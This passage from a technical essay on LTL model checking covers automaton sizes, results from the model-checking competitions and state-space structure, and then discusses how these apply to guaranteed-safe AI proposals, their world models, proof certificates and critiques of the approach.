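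Translators are still improving. The same paper introduced a method, now in Spot 2.15, for formulas whose syntax alone shows that they are obligations. It represents each state's outgoing transitions as a decision diagram whose leaves are labeled with the next states, so states can share parts of their diagrams. On 494 test formulas, it was substantially faster than Spot 2.14, and guaranteeing the smallest possible automaton of this kind took almost no extra time. Only 110 of the 959 competition formulas have the required syntax, but the method may also speed up the translation of suitable parts of the others.

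### Formulas for agents and formulas by language models

In some recent work on AI agents, LTL formulas serve as instructions. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, trained agents with a method called StructLTL to carry out tasks they had not seen during training. In one simulated environment, an agent moves crates and vases around a warehouse. One of its tasks is to put down a crate in region A and a vase at the door, in either order:

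F(crate ∧ A ∧ (A U (¬crate ∧ A))) ∧ F(vase ∧ door ∧ (door U (¬vase ∧ door)))

This formula has 23 symbols, so the general bound allows about 8 million states. Nine are enough, because each half of the formula has three stages: not started, started and finished.

Jackermeier and colleagues measured how long it takes to build the automaton for tasks of increasing depth. They used limit-deterministic automata, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

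| Depth of the task | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction time (milliseconds) | 354 | 374 | 399 | 421 |

The time grew by only 19 percent while the depth grew sixfold, and the agent has to build the automaton only once per task. Starting the translator probably takes most of that time, regardless of depth. The result is less surprising if these tasks are chains of goals, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ …)), which Jackermeier and colleagues used to test their agents up to depth 12. An automaton for such a chain needs one state per goal plus one.

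Goals that an agent may reach in any order require larger automata. One task in the study is to visit four coloured zones, F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red, which requires an automaton with 16 states. With 12 zones, it would require 4,096. In model checking, a list of requirements doesn't cause this growth, because the formula is negated first. An agent has to satisfy the formula itself, so its automaton must keep track of every goal.

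Language models may also change how people write specifications. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns natural language into LTL and Spot then builds the Büchi automaton. The 1985 argument relied on a person writing the formula and having to understand it. A language model could turn a long design document into a formula with dozens of assumptions that nobody reads closely. Or it could produce mostly response and safety properties, as people do. We can't tell which is more likely from surveys of formulas that people wrote in the 1990s.

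### A survey that would settle the question

Measuring the automata would be the easy part of a new survey. Spot is still under active development, and *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes a web page where anyone can type in a formula and see its automaton. Spot can also generate as many random formulas as needed, but these are a poor substitute for real ones. Rozier and Vardi noticed that their random formulas often simplified to something shorter, but simplification did not help with their counter formulas.

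What is missing is a public collection of industrial specifications with their assumptions included. The property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, the web page of the 1999 survey, shows what its entries contain: a description in English, the pattern and scope, the formula, the source and the field of application. A new survey would need to add at least the following:

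- every assumption behind the result, including those in the model or the tool's fairness settings
- the size of the automaton, with the name and version of the translator
- the number of reachable states in the model alone and in the product
- requirements that engineers simplified or gave up on because the tool could not handle them

The ratio of product states to model states matters most, because it measures how much the formula enlarges a particular search. The ratio is about 1.17 for the response formula in the six-robot warehouse, but assumptions can raise it greatly. If it stayed below about 10 for nearly all industrial requirements with their assumptions, the formula would usually add no more states than one extra robot. If it were often in the hundreds, exponential growth with formula size would be a practical problem even with the best translators.

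A fair test must include the requirements that engineers abandoned. If they drop a requirement whenever its automaton becomes too large, a collection of successful checks will contain only small automata, even if many requirements produce large ones.

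## How much of an enormous model a proof has to visit

Most single requirements have small automata, so nearly all the states in a typical product come from the model. The model's size makes a property hard to decide only if a tool has to visit most of those states. For the 20-robot warehouse, one query about a single step proved that two robots are never in the corridor together. Two competitions give some idea of how often tools can avoid visiting most of the states in models that other people wrote.

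### Counting states and answering questions

The Model Checking Contest compares tools on Petri nets every year. In a Petri net, events move tokens between places, and a state records how many tokens are in each place. *Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,953 instances of 147 models, where instances of the same model differ in their parameters. Each tool had 16 GB of memory and one or four processor cores. The time limit was 60 minutes for a batch of 16 formulas, or 30 minutes for a general property such as freedom from deadlock. At two bits per state, 16 GB is enough to mark 64 billion states.

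In the state-space category, the Model Checking Contest's *Rules for the MCC’2026* (2026) require four values per instance: the number of reachable states, the number of transitions, the largest number of tokens in the whole net, and the largest number in any one place. In the LTL category, each instance comes with 16 formulas that compare numbers of tokens and 16 about which events are possible. Multiplying these per-instance counts by 1,953 gives the totals in the table, which also lists the tool that computed the most values in each category.

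| Category | Values per instance | Values asked for | Tool | Values computed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL formulas | 32 | 62,496 | Tapaal | 58,135 | 93% |
| State space | 4 | 7,812 | tedd | 5,490 | 70% |

The slides also include reliability tables with lower counts, 55,343 for Tapaal and 3,849 for tedd. Under the rules, reliability depends only on values that a majority of tools, and at least three, agree on. With these counts, the shares would be 89 percent for Tapaal and 49 percent for tedd. The drop is larger for tedd, which found 2,085 values that no other competitor did.

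Neither Tapaal nor tedd entered the other's category, so part of the gap could come from differences between the tools. *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest*, by Amat, Amparore and colleagues, includes 2023 results for two tools that entered both categories.

| Tool | State-space values (of 6,712) | LTL answers (of 53,696) |
|---|---|---|
| GreatSPN | 4,003 (60%) | 22,254 (41%) |
| ITS-Tools | 2,950 (44%) | 50,523 (94%) |

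GreatSPN builds the set of reachable states as a decision diagram and checks the formula on it. ITS-Tools combines many methods, several of which do not need the whole set. ITS-Tools was worse than GreatSPN at describing state spaces but answered more than twice as many LTL questions. Some of this difference is also due to GreatSPN treating LTL formulas as CTL* formulas, which slows it down.

In 2023, no tool computed any state-space value for the models Echo, Election2020, FamilyReunion, HypercubeGrid, PolyORBNT and RERS. Of these, only FamilyReunion and RERS were also among the hardest models for LTL. Most of the other hard LTL models were coloured nets, whose tokens carry data and which become very large when a tool expands them into ordinary nets. The hardest models for CTL, however, were mostly those whose state space no tool could compute. LTL difficulty therefore seems to have depended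 more on the size of the net than on the number of states.

However, the tools rarely answered every question about a model. Together they answered all the LTL questions for 60 models and all the state-space questions for 70, though each instance had eight times as many LTL questions as state-space questions.

### How a tool can answer without building the graph

As a Petri net, the 20-robot warehouse has 201 places and 200 events. Each robot has ten places, and the remaining place contains a token while the corridor is empty. A robot takes this token when it enters the corridor and puts it back when it leaves.

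A tool can simplify the query before it searches. Tapaal uses linear programming to find parts of a formula that are always true or never true. In the warehouse, the tokens in the "corridor empty" place and the 20 "inside the corridor" places add up to 1 at the start, and no event changes that sum, so two robots cannot be inside at once. The tool can therefore replace "bad" with "false" in the formula G ¬bad, which leaves nothing to search.

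Structural reduction simplifies the net. The response formula for robot 1 depends only on whether that robot is waiting or inside, and it does not contain X, so a tool can merge the eight other local states of each robot into one, "elsewhere", without changing the answer. This leaves each robot with three local states instead of ten and shrinks the graph from 3.9 × 10^19 states to 22 × 2^19, or about 11.5 million. At 10 million states per second, an explicit search would take a second or two instead of 250,000 years.

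tedd also counts states on a reduced net, using equations that relate it to the original. In the warehouse, a state of the reduced net with j robots elsewhere represents 8^j states of the original, so a tool can add up these numbers without listing the original states. Even the 70 percent in the state-space category is therefore not a measure of how many graphs a tool can build. The contest compares describing the whole set of states with answering one question about it.

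If the formula is false, the tool may find a counterexample early. To find one, several tools use random walks, which follow one run by choosing each step at random, or searches that try promising steps first.

Amat and colleagues report a useful test of simplification from the 2023 contest, in which older tools ran both alone and with ITS-Tools' simplifier as a first step. The simplifier combines structural reductions, random and directed walks, and a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. The table shows the share of values each tool computed. Reachability formulas ask whether a condition holds in some reachable state or in all of them.

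| Tool | Reachability, alone | Reachability, with simplifier | State space, alone | State space, with simplifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcie | 34% | 94% | 40% | 43% |
| Smart | 33% | 93% | 37% | 39% |
| LTSmin | 46% | 94% | 33% | 31% |

With the simplifier, three different tools scored within a percentage point of each other on reachability, so the simplifier probably accounts for most of their success there. It hardly helped them describe state spaces. LoLA is the only tool with usable LTL results both with and without the simplifier, which raised its score from 77 to 93 percent even though LoLA already had reductions of its own. This is the contest's best evidence that tools succeed by avoiding the state graph.

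### How demanding the contest's questions are

Few of the contest's models come with requirements, so the organisers generate random formulas and replace them every year. For LTL they use programs from the Spot library, which balance the classes of property and exclude formulas that simplify to something trivial. But a nontrivial formula can still be trivial to check on a particular model. At least until 2023, the organisers did not filter out LTL formulas that a tool could settle by looking at the first few states.

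For CTL, they have used such a filter since 2020. A simple checker explores up to 2,000 states, and the generator gives priority to formulas that the checker cannot settle. The tools' combined CTL score then fell from about 90 to about 85 percent, which Amat and colleagues attribute to the better formulas. In 2026, Tapaal answered 74 percent of the CTL questions and 93 percent of the LTL questions, although CTL has the lower complexity on an explicit graph. The filter may explain part of this difference. Another likely reason is that a single run can refute any false LTL formula, while a CTL formula that mixes "on all paths" with "on some path" may depend on much more of the graph.

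In 2023, the tools refuted 70.1 percent of the LTL formulas, proved 26.7 percent (roughly 14,300) and left about 3 percent open. The summary figures do not show how many of the proofs concern models whose states no tool could count, which is the number that matters most here. Readers could calculate it from the detailed results that the organisers publish.

Engineers need proofs more often than contestants do, because engineers write requirements they expect to hold. Only 29 of the contest's 132 models in 2023 came from industrial projects.

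### Proofs about circuits

The Hardware Model Checking Competition uses circuits as its problems, and more than half of the winners' answers were proofs. The 2025 competition gave each tool one hour, 120 GB of memory and 16 processor cores per problem, and had a liveness track for the first time since 2017 (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*). The table shows the results for circuits described at the bit level.

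| Track | Problems | Best tool | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unsolved by every tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 330 | rIC3 | 274 | 99 | 175 | 46 |
| Liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 220 | 107 | 113 | 40 |

The last column follows from the published totals. The only other tool in the liveness track, super-prove, solved 182 problems, including four that nuXmv did not, which leaves 40 liveness problems that neither tool solved. Preiner and colleagues report 86 unsolved problems across both tracks, so the other 46 were safety problems.

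A circuit with 100 one-bit registers can have 10^30 states, far too many to list, so proofs for circuits of this size have to summarize states. The slides do not give the number of reachable states for each problem, so we cannot check whether the unsolved circuits had more states than the solved ones.

About 14 percent of the safety problems and 15 percent of the liveness problems remained unsolved, but the two figures are not comparable. For the safety track, the organisers removed 3,491 of 15,378 candidates because every participant solved them within 10 seconds. They also limited each family of similar problems to 35. The safety failure rate is therefore probably higher than it would be for a random sample of the whole collection. The liveness track had no such filter and reused the problems from 2017, so developers had eight years to improve their tools on them.

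The kind of data in the model made a larger difference. On models with arrays, which can represent memories, the best tool solved 165 of 310 problems. On word-level models without arrays, the best tool solved 267 of 330.

### What real state spaces look like

The hardness proofs allow any graph that a short description can generate. Real state spaces are more uniform. Pelánek, in *Properties of State Spaces and Their Applications*, measured 120 of them from the BEEM collection, each with fewer than 150,000 states, and found several regularities:

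- States have few outgoing transitions, typically about three on average.
- In all but three of the graphs, every state is at most 300 steps from the start. This distance has no clear relation to the number of states.
- Either one strongly connected component contains nearly all the states, or all the components are small.
- Graphs with more than two transitions per state on average contain many "diamonds", where two steps in either order lead to the same state.

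Short distances help a search for safety violations, and partial-order reduction exploits diamonds. Pelánek also found that products with Büchi automata look much like the models alone, which is consistent with the small automata described in the previous section.

The sample included only graphs small enough for a full analysis, although the measured properties did not change much with size within that range. Complex models, judged by description length, had longer distances and less regular graphs than toy examples. Because symbolic methods do better on regular graphs, tests on toy examples can overstate how well these methods work.

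*Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, July 2026) covers much larger graphs. It reports the number of states n and transitions for 281 graphs from the Model Checking Contest, which range from 2 states to about 10^254. The average number of outgoing transitions per state grows roughly in proportion to log n. When this average is divided by log n, the middle half of the results lie within a factor of 2.15, and all of them within a factor of 100.

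A system of s components with d states each has up to d^s states, so s is proportional to log n. If each component takes part in only a few kinds of step, the number of steps possible at any moment grows roughly in proportion to s. In the warehouse, going from 6 robots to 20 raises the average number of outgoing transitions per state only from 5.8 to 18.5.

The 281 graphs are also a selected sample, since they include only those whose states and transitions someone has counted. Models that no tool could handle are missing, so we do not know whether they follow the same rule. Only 18 of the graphs come from industry.

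### A zero-one law for LTL

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg uses the logarithmic rule to define random Kripke structures. Each possible transition is present with probability proportional to log n / n, each proposition is true in a state with a fixed probability, and all these choices are independent. The number of initial states grows with n.

As n grows, the probability that such a random structure satisfies a fixed LTL formula tends to 1 if the formula is a tautology and to 0 otherwise. A tautology is a formula that every possible run satisfies. Results of this kind, in which the limit is always 0 or 1, are called zero-one laws.

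The proof shows that each such requirement has a counterexample. A formula that is not a tautology fails on some sequence of labels made up of a lead-in followed by a repeating loop. A large random structure has so many paths that one of them almost certainly has those labels. For the response formula, the states without a grant make up a fixed share of the graph, and nearly all of them can reach one another without passing through a state with a grant. A run can therefore include a request and then circle among those states forever.

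With a single initial state, as in a Petri net, the limit can also lie between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the initial state's labels alone guarantee the formula. No labels guarantee the response formula, so its limit is still 0.

Large real systems can still meet their requirements. In the random structure, a fixed share of the states would have two robots in the corridor, but no reachable state of the warehouse does, however many robots there are, because the corridor rule is designed to prevent it. Real transitions are not independent either. Robot 2's step from one place to the next appears in the graph for almost every arrangement of the other robots, and this repetition produces the diamonds. For such reasons, Pelánek warned against testing algorithms on random graphs, although he had a simpler kind of random graph in mind.

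The law describes how often the answer is "no", not how quickly a model checker reaches it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg leaves the average running time of model checkers on these structures to future research. Deciding whether the limit for a given formula is 0 or 1 is PSPACE-complete, because it amounts to deciding whether the formula is a tautology.

### Predicting difficulty before running a tool

When a tool solves a huge model in the competition, one side can say that size does not matter and the other that the model was easy. To settle the point, we would need a measure of a model's structure that a program can calculate from the model's description and that predicts, before any tool runs, how hard a property will be to check.

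The number of states is not a measure of how much of a model a proof has to visit, as Clarke and colleagues' two circuits showed. Pelánek's measurements do not provide one either. A random walk with ten times as many steps as the graph has states covered some graphs completely and less than 3 percent of others, and none of the measured properties predicted which. On random graphs, the average number of transitions predicted coverage well, so an experiment using only random graphs would have been misleading.

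Even the size of a graph is hard to guess from a partial search. People, decision trees and neural networks were given the first few levels of a breadth-first search and had to classify the whole graph as less than 4 times, 4 to 32 times or more than 32 times as large as the part searched. All three were right about 55 percent of the time. A tool in the 2018 Model Checking Contest was meant to choose the best technique from data on earlier results, but Amat and colleagues describe it as "not really successful".

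Research on SAT solvers offers a more promising candidate. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) splits an unsatisfiable formula into chunks and joins them with interpolants, which summarize what the solver needs from the earlier chunks to work on the next. This decomposition is called a proofdoor. If the summaries are small, the whole formula can have a short proof. In bounded model checking, the steps of the run are natural chunks. For the corridor rule, the summary after every step could be "at most one robot is inside", however many states the model has.

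Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the idea on formulas from industrial bounded model checking in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026). Proofdoor size correlated with solver performance. When they scrambled some of the formulas, the proofdoors grew and the solver slowed down, which is better evidence than the correlation alone. The researchers believe proofdoor size is the first measure that both tracks solver behaviour on industrial formulas and comes with a theorem that guarantees short proofs.

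Engineers cannot yet use proofdoors to predict how hard a check will be. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* shows that a poor split of a formula can force exponentially large summaries even when another split keeps them small. Finding a good split may take about as much work as solving the problem. In bounded model checking, a small proofdoor guarantees a short proof only for runs up to the bound.

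The Model Checking Contest would be a good place to test any such measure, because the organisers keep some new models secret until developers have submitted their tools. The 2026 contest had five secret models, with 98 instances in total. One is a coloured net with 4 places, and another has instances with up to 130,004 places. Researchers could rank the instances by predicted difficulty, publish the ranking before the tools run, and compare it with the results, counting the instances that no tool solves as the hardest.

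## Short safety specifications over enormous AI world models

Some AI safety researchers want proofs about AI systems in which the requirement may fit on one line while the model describes part of the physical world. By the 1985 argument, a short formula and a large model are a favourable combination, because the time bound is only linear in the size of the model's explicit graph. But the graph of such a model has too many states for any computer to enumerate, so even a linear-time check is infeasible.

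### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that other people can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

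A model checker could serve as the verifier. The AI system and the world model together would form the Kripke structure, and the specification would be the LTL formula. The proposal also allows infinite-state models and guarantees that only bound the probability of harm, and it uses "safety" for any important requirement. A finite model with a formula such as G ¬harm is one of the simplest cases, so any difficulty there also affects the general proposal.

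Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" in producing and verifying their most ambitious option, a world model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. They suggest building large models from approximate modules, leaving out detail that the specification does not need, verifying behaviour over shorter periods, and using AI to do much of the proof work.

The verifier can check a plan or a program without analysing the AI that produced it. Dalrymple explains this in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, by comparing unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The AI works inside a container and produces software, perhaps including a few small neural networks, along with a proof. People deploy the software only after checking the proof.

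This answers part of an objection that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing library, makes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He also objects that the proposal moves the problem into the world model. The containment vessel does not help with that.

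### Two hundred variables and four automaton states

Suppose that an AI system directs robots in a warehouse where people also work, and that the world model has 200 yes-or-no variables. A state takes 25 bytes to store, and there are 2^200 possible states, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The specification is that after someone presses the stop button, the robots keep still for the next two steps:

G(stop → X(still ∧ X still))

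The formula has 8 symbols, and four states are enough for an automaton for its negation. The automaton stays in the first state until it nondeterministically selects a press as one the robots will ignore. The second and third states track the two steps after that press, and the fourth accepts any continuation once a robot has moved.

The product can have four times as many states as the model, 6.4 × 10^60. Adding two variables to the model would have the same effect. At 10 million states per second, visiting every state of the model would take 5 × 10^45 years, and visiting every state of the product would take 2 × 10^46 years. Shortening the formula could therefore save at most three quarters of the time, and the search would still be impossible.

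A learned world model would probably be much larger. If its state consists of 200 numbers with 32 bits each, the state takes 6,400 bits and the model has more than 10^1926 possible states, but the formula still adds only two bits.

A checker can't list this many states, but the property may still be easy to prove. If a simple rule in the controller stops the robots, a query about three consecutive states might prove the property, however many other variables the model has. The difficulty depends on how the model computes its next state.

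### When a neural network computes the next state

In a learned world model, a neural network may compute the next state from the current state and the AI system's action. On a computer, every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, so the network is a Boolean circuit, though perhaps a very large one. The proof that checking Gp is PSPACE-hard for compact models also applies to such networks.

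We can see this by building a network for the small Turing machine from that proof. The variables are the same, with 1 for true and 0 for false: tᵢ for a 1 in cell i, hᵢ for the head at cell i, and y for acceptance. A common type of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the result or 0, whichever is larger. Two such neurons for each cell detect what the head is reading:

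aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ + tᵢ − 1)

bᵢ = max(0, hᵢ − tᵢ)

The first outputs 1 exactly when the head is at cell i and reads a 1, and the second when it reads a 0. The next state is then

tᵢ′ = max(0, tᵢ − hᵢ)

hᵢ′ = 1 − max(0, 1 − aᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ)

y′ = 1 − max(0, 1 − y − b₁ − … − b_S)

The first cell has no aᵢ₋₁ term. On the input 1, 1, 0 with the head at the first cell, a₁ is 1 and every bᵢ is 0. The network therefore clears the first cell, moves the head to the second and leaves y at 0, as the machine should.

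The network has two hidden layers and about five neurons per cell, including those that pass values on unchanged, so 1,000 cells need about 5,000 neurons. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Rounding causes no errors, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic is exact on small whole numbers.

As in that proof, the number of neurons per cell does not depend on the length of the tape, so we can reduce any problem in PSPACE to checking Gp on a neural transition function of polynomial size. Checking Gp is also in PSPACE, since a checker can compute the network's output in polynomial time and Cheng's upper bound then applies. The worst-case complexity is therefore the same for a finite-precision network as for handwritten rules.

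*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses PSPACE-hardness as one of two obstacles to certifying highly capable AI, and describes the safety of a fixed finite structure as decidable but intractable in the worst case. For a property as simple as Gp, this worst-case intractability applies only when the structure is described compactly. We chose the weights above to simulate a Turing machine. A network trained to predict where boxes will be may behave much more regularly, although ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

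Finite precision also makes verification harder in practice. Hatfield-Dodds warns that if a verifier treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, its conclusions may not apply to the network that actually runs. A verifier can avoid this by modelling every rounding step, but then checking even a single transition means modelling every arithmetic operation in the network.

### Whether the specification stays short

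The formula G ¬harm has three symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a robust definition of harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. The formula is short only because the model contains the definition of "harm". If a neural network determines which states count as harmful, that network becomes part of the model.

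Some specifications are long lists. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a ranked set of rules that may include temporal formulas, costs and bounds on probabilities. An engineer can check the rules one by one if they must all always hold, but not if a car may break one rule to keep a more important one, because whether the violation was allowed depends on both rules.

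Assumptions about people add further conditions to the specification, and their form affects how large the automaton becomes. The table shows how many automaton states ten assumptions of the same kind may need.

| Assumption | States for ten of them |
|---|---|
| Person i never steps in front of a moving robot | 1 |
| Operator i eventually answers every alarm | 1,024 |
| Operator i answers every alarm within ten steps | up to 26 billion |

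The first kind has the form G a. Ten of these are equivalent to a single G applied to a conjunction, so one state is enough. The second kind is the response assumption described earlier. An engineer proving a safety property can usually leave it out, because a collision happens after finitely many steps and the operators could still answer their alarms afterwards. The third kind does matter for safety, and its automaton has to record how long the oldest unanswered alarm has been waiting. This takes 11 states per operator and up to 11^10 for ten operators, about as many as 35 extra variables would add.

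Modelling people may add more states. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest a nondeterministic world model that lists the possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to cover. Ten people who can each be in any of 100 places multiply the number of states by 10^20, equivalent to adding about 66 Boolean variables. If the model also lets them do anything at any time, someone can walk into a moving robot and the proof fails. The engineer then has to exclude that behaviour with an assumption, and the guarantee holds only while people behave as assumed.

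Some requirements compare two runs, such as "the AI never causes a collision that would not have happened if it had done nothing". An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so a model checker would need to combine two copies of the world model. With 200 Boolean variables per copy, the combined model has 2^400 possible states, or about 2.6 × 10^120. A requirement that compares only the overall probabilities of a collision doesn't need the combined model, because the verifier can calculate each probability separately.

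For finite models, realistic assumptions can make the specification matter, but what those assumptions require of the model will often matter more. A short formula can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a specification with the wrong meaning would give false assurance.

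### Finding a proof and checking one

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI put much of their hope in a different asymmetry, which is that a proof may take enormous effort to find but a simple program can check it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says that a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. People would then need to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI that found the proof.

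The usual proof certificate for Gp is an inductive invariant that implies p. If the model has 200 Boolean variables, checking that no transition leaves the invariant requires a query about two states instead of a search through 10^60 states. The query has 400 state variables, plus any others the transition function needs.

This query can still be difficult, because a SAT solver must show that no pair of states violates the condition, which is coNP-complete in general. The solver can output a proof for a simpler program to check, but the proof may be very long. When people say that checking takes little compute, they usually mean checking this proof.

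Experience with hardware is encouraging. The Hardware Model Checking Competition first made certificates mandatory in 2024, both for properties that hold and for properties that fail. In *Introducing certificates to the hardware model checking competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the certificates were compact and that checking them added "minimal overhead". The winner also outperformed the best earlier model checker, which did not produce certificates. These results cover only problems that a tool has already solved, so they cannot show how large a certificate would be for a problem that no tool can solve.

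Unless NP equals PSPACE, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely, some compact models that satisfy Gp have no certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. If they all had one, a PSPACE-complete problem would be in NP. Allowing the checker to use a SAT solver would not help much. If every such model had an invariant of polynomial length, which a SAT solver could check, PSPACE would equal the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse. A more capable AI may find short proofs faster, but only for systems that have them.

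Supporters can reasonably reply that they don't have to verify arbitrary systems. An AI that designs a controller can choose one that is easy to verify, and if it cannot find a controller with a proof, people can refuse to deploy its design. The worst-case result allows this, just as it allows engineers to design a circuit with a simple invariant. But designers have less freedom with the world model, which must cover everything relevant that the environment can do.

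AI has already reduced the work of finding proofs about software. In the 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on the subject, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. On a 2025 benchmark with over 12,000 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. These tasks start from a finished specification, so they do not test whether AI can write a correct one or build a world model. Ammann says that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains hard.

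### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can also serve as the certificate. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses small networks to prove LTL properties of hardware designs. The method has to show that no run of the design's product with the automaton for the negated property visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The network V assigns a whole number, called a rank, to every product state, and the method also chooses a threshold κ. The certificate is valid if two conditions hold:

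1. Every initial state has rank at most κ.
2. Whenever a product state has rank at most κ, no transition from it increases the rank, and every transition reduces the rank by at least 1 if the green light is on.

The states with rank at most κ form an inductive invariant, because a run that starts among them can never leave. There are finitely many ranks, so the rank can fall only finitely often along a run. The green light can therefore come on only finitely often, so the model satisfies the formula.

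In the warehouse where robots take turns in the corridor, the rank could be the number of steps that can still happen before robot 1 gets through. Each step by another robot reduces this number while robot 1 waits. Product states where the automaton has not yet guessed that a request will go unanswered can all share one larger rank.

The method finds the network by alternating between two solvers. One chooses weights that satisfy the conditions on the examples collected so far. The other searches all states for a violation and adds any it finds to the examples. The loop starts without examples and ends when the second solver proves that no violation exists, so a badly trained network cannot produce a false proof. The method first tries a linear function for each automaton state. If no suitable weights exist, it adds a hidden layer with one neuron and then widens that layer.

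Formula length has some effect here, since each automaton state has its own weights and the method makes a separate query for each pair of automaton states. Most of the test formulas are short, such as FG ¬rst → GF sig, which means that if the reset signal eventually stays off, the signal sig keeps recurring.

Giacobbe and colleagues ran their prototype and three established model checkers on 634 tasks from 11 hardware designs, with a time limit of five hours per task. The table shows how many tasks each tool solved.

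| Tool | Safety (206) | Liveness (219) | Both combined (209) | Total (634) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 190 | 192 | 172 | 554 |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 | 540 |
| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 | 435 |
| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 | 380 |

In total, the neural method solved only 14 more tasks than nuXmv, but its speed advantage was much larger. On 36 percent of the combined tasks it was at least 1,000 times faster than the fastest other tool, and on 18 percent it was the only tool to finish in time. Linear functions alone solved 48 percent of all tasks, compared with 87 percent for the full method, so the hidden layer contributed a lot.

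The results varied with the design. For a design that stretches the clock signal of a data bus, the neural method solved 3 of 20 combined tasks, while ABC solved all 20. For another that alternates between loading and storing, the neural method solved all 32 and ABC solved 7. Only two of the neural method's failures were timeouts, and the rest came from crashes and numerical errors in the solver that chose the weights, or from a lack of suitable weights within the allowed limits. A different solver raised the success rate to 96 percent but was about seven times slower on average.

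This is good evidence that a learned certificate can replace a huge search when a system makes progress in a regular way, as a counter does. Most of the designs contain counters or simple controllers, and Giacobbe and colleagues describe them as textbook-level. In every task, the neural network serves as the proof and the system being checked is ordinary hardware, so the experiment does not show that the method can handle a world model whose transitions come from a large network.

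### Whether a small enough world model can be trusted

Critics mainly question whether the model is true. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof would be about a severely simplified and uncertain picture of the world. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that if none of the models available to an AI system fits reality, its behaviour can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic.

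Ammann accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model, but says that the model needs to be sound, not exact. If a temperature always stays below 50 degrees, a model that allows every value below 50 is sound, even though it doesn't predict the temperature precisely. This is the same idea as the abstraction that left out 18 of the 20 robots, and it causes false alarms in the same way. Someone also has to establish that nothing the model rules out can happen in reality.

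Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree about machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would require quantum chemistry and knowledge of biology far beyond what exists. Ammann replies that to rule out infection by a virus, a verifier could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, this means 50,000 small checks instead of a simulation of the whole body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies. It greatly shrinks the model, but every check still depends on correct chemistry.

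Shorter time horizons make checking easier and limit the effect of errors in the model. Deciding whether a compact model can reach a bad state within a short, fixed number of steps is in NP, whereas the question without a limit is PSPACE-complete. For 20 steps of a model with 200 variables, bounded model checking needs 4,200 variables plus the transition function. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 98 percent for 20 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. For a property such as Gp, which covers an infinite run, the bound falls to zero unless the model is perfect.

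Dickson objects that guarantees over short periods would not be useful. In response, Ammann proposes adding a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the advanced AI will keep the system in a region from which the backup can recover. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. This makes the repeated checks much easier, but someone must first prove that the backup can recover from every state in the region. Although that proof concerns a simpler controller, it isn't limited to a short horizon.

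The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several. Ammann recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to work for chatbots or for systems dominated by chaotic dynamics or individual human choices. They differ on how many important risks fall within the well-understood areas.

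### The state of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple started it, and Ammann now directs it. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could control systems such as electricity grids under mathematical guarantees.

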